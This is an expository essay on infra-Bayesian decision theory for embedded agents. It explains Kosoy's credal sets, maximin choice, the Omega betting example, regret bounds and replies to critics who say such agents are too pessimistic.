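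Lewandowski and colleagues give their agents a goal called *interactivity*, which is the description length of the agent's future behaviour minus the description length of that same behaviour given the agent's past. An agent scores close to zero if it always presses the same button, because its future is already simple, or if it presses buttons at random, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. To score highly, an agent has to behave in complex ways that it could learn to predict from experience.

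No program can compute description length in general, so in practice they use prediction errors. They compare a predictor that has stopped learning with one that continues, and score the agent by how much larger the first predictor's errors are. They prove that an agent with this goal is always limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. The second result follows almost directly from the definition, since the two predictors make the same errors if neither is learning.

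Agents struggled to keep learning indefinitely, even when they had no other goal. In experiments where an agent observed only its own actions, deep networks with a standard nonlinear design soon stopped scoring well, while deep linear networks continued to score well and did better with more layers.

The theorem doesn't show that every embedded agent has to keep learning. A thermostat in an empty house can settle on a fixed rule and lose nothing. But an agent with an ordinary goal may also benefit from continual adjustment. In the growing blocks of heads and tails, an agent that always guesses the same side as the last flip makes at most ten mistakes in 1,023 flips, while Laplace's rule makes about 340. In a stable world, though, forgetting the past can lead to more mistakes. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, copying the last flip is wrong 48 percent of the time, while always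 guessing heads is wrong 40 percent. The agent therefore needs to know something about how its world changes to know how quickly to forget.

### Is approximately right good enough?

Kosoy objects that relying on approximate models leaves good behaviour unexplained. Without realizability, an agent may still do well, but we can no longer use the usual theorems to explain why or to predict when it will stop doing well. The growing blocks and the regression problem show that this matters, because in both cases a standard method fails on data that look harmless.

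One could reply that real agents have only ever had relative guarantees and the ability to correct their mistakes, and that these are enough. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) assumes that a useful world model doesn't need to capture every aspect of its environment. Relative guarantees also exist for actions. In 2002, Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published an algorithm for choosing between slot machines whose payouts an adversary has fixed in advance. The algorithm needs no true hypothesis about the payouts, yet with ten machines, a million plays and payouts of up to a dollar, its expected winnings are within about $13,000 of what the best single machine would have paid.

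That guarantee depends on the payouts staying the same whatever the agent does. Usually, though, an action changes what is possible afterwards. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one of which leads to a dead end and locks once the agent is through. No method of correcting mistakes will help if it picks that door. Realizability doesn't solve this problem either, since an agent may have the true hypothesis in its class without yet knowing which one is true. But an agent whose prior includes the truth can at least weigh the risk, whereas one whose hypotheses all imply that both doors are safe has no reason to hesitate.

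Continual correction therefore works best when mistakes do little harm, are easy to see and reverse, and can't be exploited by someone who predicts them better than the agent does. Much of ordinary life is like this, which may be why people manage so well with false models. The relative guarantee still doesn't explain why an agent's class should contain a hypothesis worth imitating.

Since the agent can't run the short exact description of the universe, any hypothesis it uses must be an approximation. Simple laws might help explain why good approximations exist, as they do for planets and gases, but that is a different claim from realizability. Kosoy wants a guarantee for agents whose hypotheses are right about some features of the world and leave the rest open.

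## Do Kosoy's partial hypotheses avoid the problem they were built for?

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can cover some of the agent's observations and leave the rest open, including things the agent can't feasibly predict. The world then only has to have the properties that one of the hypotheses specifies, rather than match a complete description.

### Half of a sequence

On AXRP, Kosoy explained the idea with an endless sequence of bits. Suppose every bit in an even position is 0, and the bits in odd positions follow no rule the agent could ever work out. The odd-position bits might even be uncomputable, for example if each one records whether a particular program ever stops running.

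The hypothesis "every even bit is 0" is true of this sequence. We represent it as the set of all probability distributions over sequences that make the even bits 0 with probability one. This is a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. For a single coin flip, a credal set is an interval, such as all chances of heads from 30 to 45 percent.

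Filan asked why an agent unsure which distribution in the set is right couldn't just put a prior over them. Averaging them produces a single distribution again, and that distribution makes predictions about the odd bits. Suppose it treats these bits as independent flips of a fair coin. The agent is then practically certain that the first million odd bits contain between 497,500 and 502,500 ones, although the original hypothesis implied nothing about their number. Averaging over all possible biases, as Laplace's rule does, removes this belief but makes the agent certain that the share of ones will converge to some fixed value. Since the agent has to compute the average, it also returns to the dogmatic belief that the whole world takes little compute to predict.

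An infra-Bayesian agent therefore never averages over the distributions within a credal set, but it does have a prior over hypotheses, each of which is a credal set. One hypothesis might describe the even bits, another the odd bits, and a third only the relation between each bit and the next.

### Choosing by the worst case

An agent with a set of distributions can't calculate a single expected reward for an action. Instead, it follows the *maximin* rule. It finds the lowest expected reward each action has under any distribution in the set, and picks the action for which this is highest.

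*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy 2024) illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg puzzle. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from one of the urns has the colour you named. People usually value red and black equally but pay less for bets on the second urn. A Bayesian who values red and black equally must value every bet at $50, because the values of the two bets on each urn add up to $100. Under the rule, if the credal set for the second urn allows any chance of red from 40 to 60 percent, each bet on that urn is worth $40, compared with $50 for the first. Holding both bets on the second urn is still worth $100, because one of them is sure to pay.

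When the agent has several hypotheses C₁, C₂ and so on, with prior weights w₁, w₂ and so on, it gives each action a the score

Σ wᵢ × (the lowest expected reward of a under any distribution in Cᵢ).

So the agent assumes the worst within each set but takes an ordinary average across the sets.

### The predictor who picks the question

Suppose a predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, A and B, and the four combinations of correct answers are equally likely. In each round, Omega asks a player one of the questions, and the player can say yes, say no or decline to bet. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega can predict the correct answers and what the player would say to each question.

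Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his reply has no bearing on which question Omega asks or what the correct answer is. He doesn't have to assume that Omega chooses at random. Whatever his probabilities are, once he hears the question he must consider either yes or no at least 50 percent likely to be correct. He therefore expects to earn at least 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1, or five cents, by giving the likelier answer, so he always bets. Suppose he plans to say yes to both questions. Omega can then choose as follows.

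| Correct answer to A | Correct answer to B | Question Omega asks | Result of saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | A | Bob wins $1.10 |
| yes | no | B | Bob loses $1 |
| no | yes | A | Bob loses $1 |
| no | no | A | Bob loses $1 |

Bob is right only a quarter of the time, so he expects to lose 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10, or $0.475, per round. The same thing happens with any other pair of answers.

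Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her credal set contains every distribution that Bob could have chosen, so Omega's choice may depend on the correct answers in any way. For each pair of replies she might give, her expected loss is $0.475 under one of these distributions. Declining earns zero under all of them, so she declines.

Bob could avoid the loss by dropping the assumption that Omega's choice is independent of his replies, and adopting the hypothesis that, whatever he says, he will be wrong three times out of four. He would then have to believe that yes is probably wrong if he says yes, and that no is probably wrong if he says no. This doesn't require his reply to change the correct answer, since Omega may have picked the question by studying his habits.

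Bob could also learn this from his losses. Each round favours the new hypothesis over even odds by about 0.19 bits on average, so even if it started a thousand times less likely, it would become equally likely after about 53 rounds. The example therefore shows only that a Bayesian needs the right hypothesis, which in this case is short and easy to use. Ingrid's set has the advantage of covering every way Omega might choose, including ways that Bob lacks the resources to model.

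Ingrid's caution also depends on her having no private source of randomness. If she could answer by flipping a fair coin that Omega can't predict, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked. She would then gain an average of five cents a round under every distribution in her set, so she would bet under the maximin rule. Kosoy notes that choosing at random can improve the worst case in this way, whereas a Bayesian always has a non-random choice that looks just as good. Bob therefore sees no reason to flip the coin, though he could.

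### Remembering what might have happened

Worst-case reasoning also complicates learning from evidence. Kosoy explained on AXRP that an agent may abandon its earlier plan if it simply applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in its set.

For example, suppose an agent sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the toss, the plan of always saying "tails" has an expected reward of 0.5 in the first world and 0.75 in the second, and the plan of naming the side that came up has an expected reward of 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Always saying "tails" therefore has the better worst case, 0.5 rather than 0.25.

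Once the coin lands heads, either word earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so the agent would no longer have a reason to prefer "tails". Kosoy and Appel's update rule prevents this by recording what the agent would have earned, on average, from the branch where the coin landed tails. Under the agent's plan, this amount is 0.5 in the first world and 0.25 in the second. When the agent adds these amounts back, "tails" has the better worst case again. A credal set cannot record these amounts, so Kosoy and Appel's full theory uses more general objects.

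### What the agent can count on

The central guarantee applies when the true world lies in one of the agent's sets and the class of sets is *learnable*. The agent then does at least as well as that set's worst case allows, in the limit as the weight it gives future rewards approaches the weight it gives present ones.

We can see why in a simple case that Kosoy has pointed out, where the agent has finitely many hypotheses and its life consists of episodes that each start afresh. Each hypothesis has a plan with the best worst case. The agent can treat these plans as slot machines and choose between them with the algorithm that Auer and his colleagues published in 2002. Suppose there are ten hypotheses, one of them is true, and its plan earns at least 60 cents per episode on average, whatever the world does within that hypothesis's limits. Over a million episodes, that plan would earn at least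 $600,000. The algorithm's expected earnings would fall short of that by at most about $13,000, even if the agent never found out which hypothesis was true.

Several partial hypotheses can be true at once. If an agent earns a point for each bit it guesses correctly and can't randomize, the hypothesis that the even bits are 0 guarantees it an average of half a point per guess. If the odd bits are all 1, the hypothesis that the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are 1 is also true, and it guarantees a full point per guess. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an agent with this kind of regret bound does at least about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. A vague hypothesis therefore doesn't hold the agent back if a more informative one is also true.

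Requiring the class to be learnable rules out traps, such as a door that locks behind the agent for good. Kosoy thinks something like the absence of traps is enough to make a class learnable, but acknowledges that the question needs more work.

### How fast the agent learns

The slot-machine method becomes useless when there are too many hypotheses, because its possible shortfall grows roughly with the square root of their number. Kosoy studies infinite classes of hypotheses in a setting where the agent repeatedly chooses an action and each action has a fixed but unknown credal set of outcomes. In each round, the outcome's distribution can be any member of the chosen action's set and can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent's *regret* is the reward it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets, minus the reward it gets in the worst case.

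One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed average number of trips to the beach and the cinema combined, but nobody can predict the split, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. A hypothesis specifies the average total and leaves the split open. After N days, the regret of her algorithm is at most proportional to √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, so over a hundred times as many days the bound on average daily regret is a tenth as large.

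The theorem has four main assumptions. Each set may restrict only the average outcome, and only by linear equations. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome that doesn't change too steeply. Each hypothesis must be identified by a finite list of numbers, which enter the equations linearly. The restriction to equations matters because Kosoy found that learning is often slow in simple examples that use inequalities, such as "this action pays at least 30 cents on average". In the best cases, regret grows only with a power of the logarithm of N, but this requires that whenever a false hypothesis would guarantee more reward than the true one and lead the agent to a worse action, its predictions for that action are wrong by at least some fixed margin.

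Kosoy's limit grows with the square of the number of dimensions in the hypothesis space, and Appel and Kosoy reduce this to linear growth. With 100 dimensions and N rounds, ignoring all other factors, the first limit is 100²√N, which is smaller than N only after a hundred million rounds. The second is 100√N, which is smaller than N after ten thousand rounds.

Their method uses a betting market, similar to the one in Garrabrant induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecast is far outside the set of distributions the hypothesis allows. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, which limits how much any of them can win and therefore how wrong the forecasts can be. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total error, measured by a standard squared distance between distributions, stays below about 12 with 99 percent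 confidence.

The market also needs a pessimist, a bettor who profits when the market's forecast of reward is too high. Suppose a true hypothesis implies that a machine pays at least 70 cents, and the machine actually pays 80. A forecast of 90 cents is consistent with the hypothesis, so that hypothesis's bettor has no reason to bet against the forecast, but the pessimist can profit by doing so.

Appel and Kosoy also consider agents that move between states during an episode. With S states, A actions, T episodes of H steps each and a condition that keeps the total reward per episode small, they prove a limit of about H√(S³AT). The limit in earlier work grew with T^(2/3). But even in a tiny world with ten states, five actions and ten steps per episode, the new limit is smaller than T only after about 500,000 episodes.

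Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could do as well. This is a serious gap, because the main reason for giving up ordinary hypotheses was that the agent has limited computing power. The results bound how many rounds the agent needs but not how much it has to compute between rounds.

### Has realizability come back?

Appel and Kosoy write that the realizability assumption becomes "much weaker and more realistic", but they don't claim to have removed it. The world's behaviour must still lie within one of the agent's sets, for every action and after every possible history.

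A partial hypothesis can easily contain the truth. The set of all distributions always does, but it is useless because every action then has the same worst case. A set containing only the exact laws of physics, with the right starting state and bridge rule, would be informative, but the agent couldn't use it. A helpful hypothesis has to contain the truth, take little enough computing for the agent to use, and rule out enough distributions to give some actions a better worst case than others.

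Kosoy thinks this is a reasonable assumption about the world, because the universe only needs to have some simple, easy-to-compute properties that the agent can exploit. A Bayesian with limited computing power would need the whole universe to be easy to compute.

Cryptographic generators can provide an example of such a property. Suppose a quantum measurement selects the seed, and the agent bets on the next million bits. It can't use the true law, and the hypothesis that the bits are coin flips is false. But it could use as its hypothesis the set of all distributions that no small circuit can distinguish from coin flips with an advantage of more than one in a billion. This set is convex, and it contains the true law if the generator is secure enough. If a bet pays between zero and one dollar and a small circuit can settle it, its value under every distribution in the set is within a billionth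 of a dollar of its value under coin flips. The agent can therefore bet as if the bits were coin flips and still have a true hypothesis.

Credal sets can also express rough knowledge. "Every even bit is 0" is false if there is a single exception, but "each even bit is 0 with a probability of at least 99.9 percent, whatever came before" might still be true. Appel and Kosoy consider this an advantage over methods that use one approximate model. Those methods typically need the model to be nearly right everywhere, but realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. A credal set could allow a narrow range of probabilities for dry roads and a wide range for icy ones.

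But extra room for error can greatly reduce the worst-case expected reward over a long period. The robot on the walkway, for example, earns nothing more once it falls. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling at each step, its expected reward over 1,000 steps is about 632. If its set allows any chance up to 1 in 100 at each step, the worst case is only about 99. The robot might then prefer to stay at home for a guaranteed reward of 100.

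One commenter suspects that an infra-Bayesian agent would need infeasibly detailed laws to work well. We can see the problem in another of Appel and Kosoy's examples, a robot that cleans and cooks in a house where people live. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects fairly well, and a set of distributions describes the people. If the set allows the people to do anything, the worst case is that they stop the robot from doing any task, so it has no reason to try. A stronger hypothesis might be that people let the robot past at least 90 percent of the time. But this has to hold after every history, including when the kitchen is on fire or the children have decided to tease the robot. Adding the exceptions could bring back much of the detail that the set was supposed to leave out.

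Neither side has a proof. In Kosoy's traffic model, a hypothesis with only two unknown numbers is useful without predicting how people divide their trips, but she calls the example extremely simplistic. Nobody has specified a class of sets for an ordinary house and shown that one of those sets is both true and informative enough to act on. The sceptic accepts that the laws can be less detailed than a Bayesian's, but asks which theory more clearly describes an agent that can't fully follow either.

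### Is the agent too pessimistic?

The same commenter finds infra-Bayesianism unnecessarily paranoid. Another reader points out that in the worst case he will have a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, but he doesn't plan his life around that. Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent wouldn't either. One of its hypotheses can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that hypothesis and plan accordingly. She says the agent assumes the worst only about things that are unknowable as well as unknown.

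A hopeless hypothesis also doesn't affect the agent's choice if it makes every action equally bad. Suppose an agent gives 95 percent of its weight to the hypothesis that two slot machines pay 0.6 and 0.4 on average, and 5 percent to the hypothesis that a meteor will soon destroy everything. Under the second hypothesis, both machines give a reward of 0, so their weighted scores are 0.57 and 0.38. The agent chooses the better machine, as it would without the meteor hypothesis.

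A disaster hypothesis still affects the comparison between actions if one of them would soften the disaster. Suppose the agent could spend the day saying goodbye to its friends, which is worth 0.1 normally and 0.3 if a meteor is coming. Saying goodbye scores only 0.11, so the agent still plays the machine. It would say goodbye only if the meteor hypothesis had more than 62.5 percent of the weight. If the designer had instead put "meteor" and "no meteor" into a single set, the machine's worst case would be 0 and the goodbye's would be 0.1, so the agent would say goodbye every day. How pessimistic the agent is therefore depends on how its designer divides the possibilities into sets.

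A third critic imagines an agent that understands everything except one fundamental particle. It might treat data from a particle experiment as the work of a hostile superintelligence and blow up the laboratory. Kosoy answers that infra-Bayesian agents start with a prior over many hypotheses, rather than with complete uncertainty that they gradually reduce. Some of these hypotheses could describe the particle's behaviour in more detail. Similarly, an agent that suspects the odd-numbered bits of a sequence favour 1 can have a hypothesis that says so. It could try a few bets and stop if it kept losing, so it would lose little if the suspicion was wrong.

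Kosoy uses the worst case because it provides a guarantee. If the true world is in the set, the agent can count on at least the set's worst-case value. Assuming the best case provides no similar guarantee. In the bet against Omega, an agent that assumed the best case would expect Omega to ask a question it can answer correctly, and would lose $0.475 a round.

These replies depend on the agent having a more informative hypothesis that is true. If the only true hypothesis about the people in the house allows them to do anything, the guarantee gives the robot no reason to start cleaning, even if they would have let it past.
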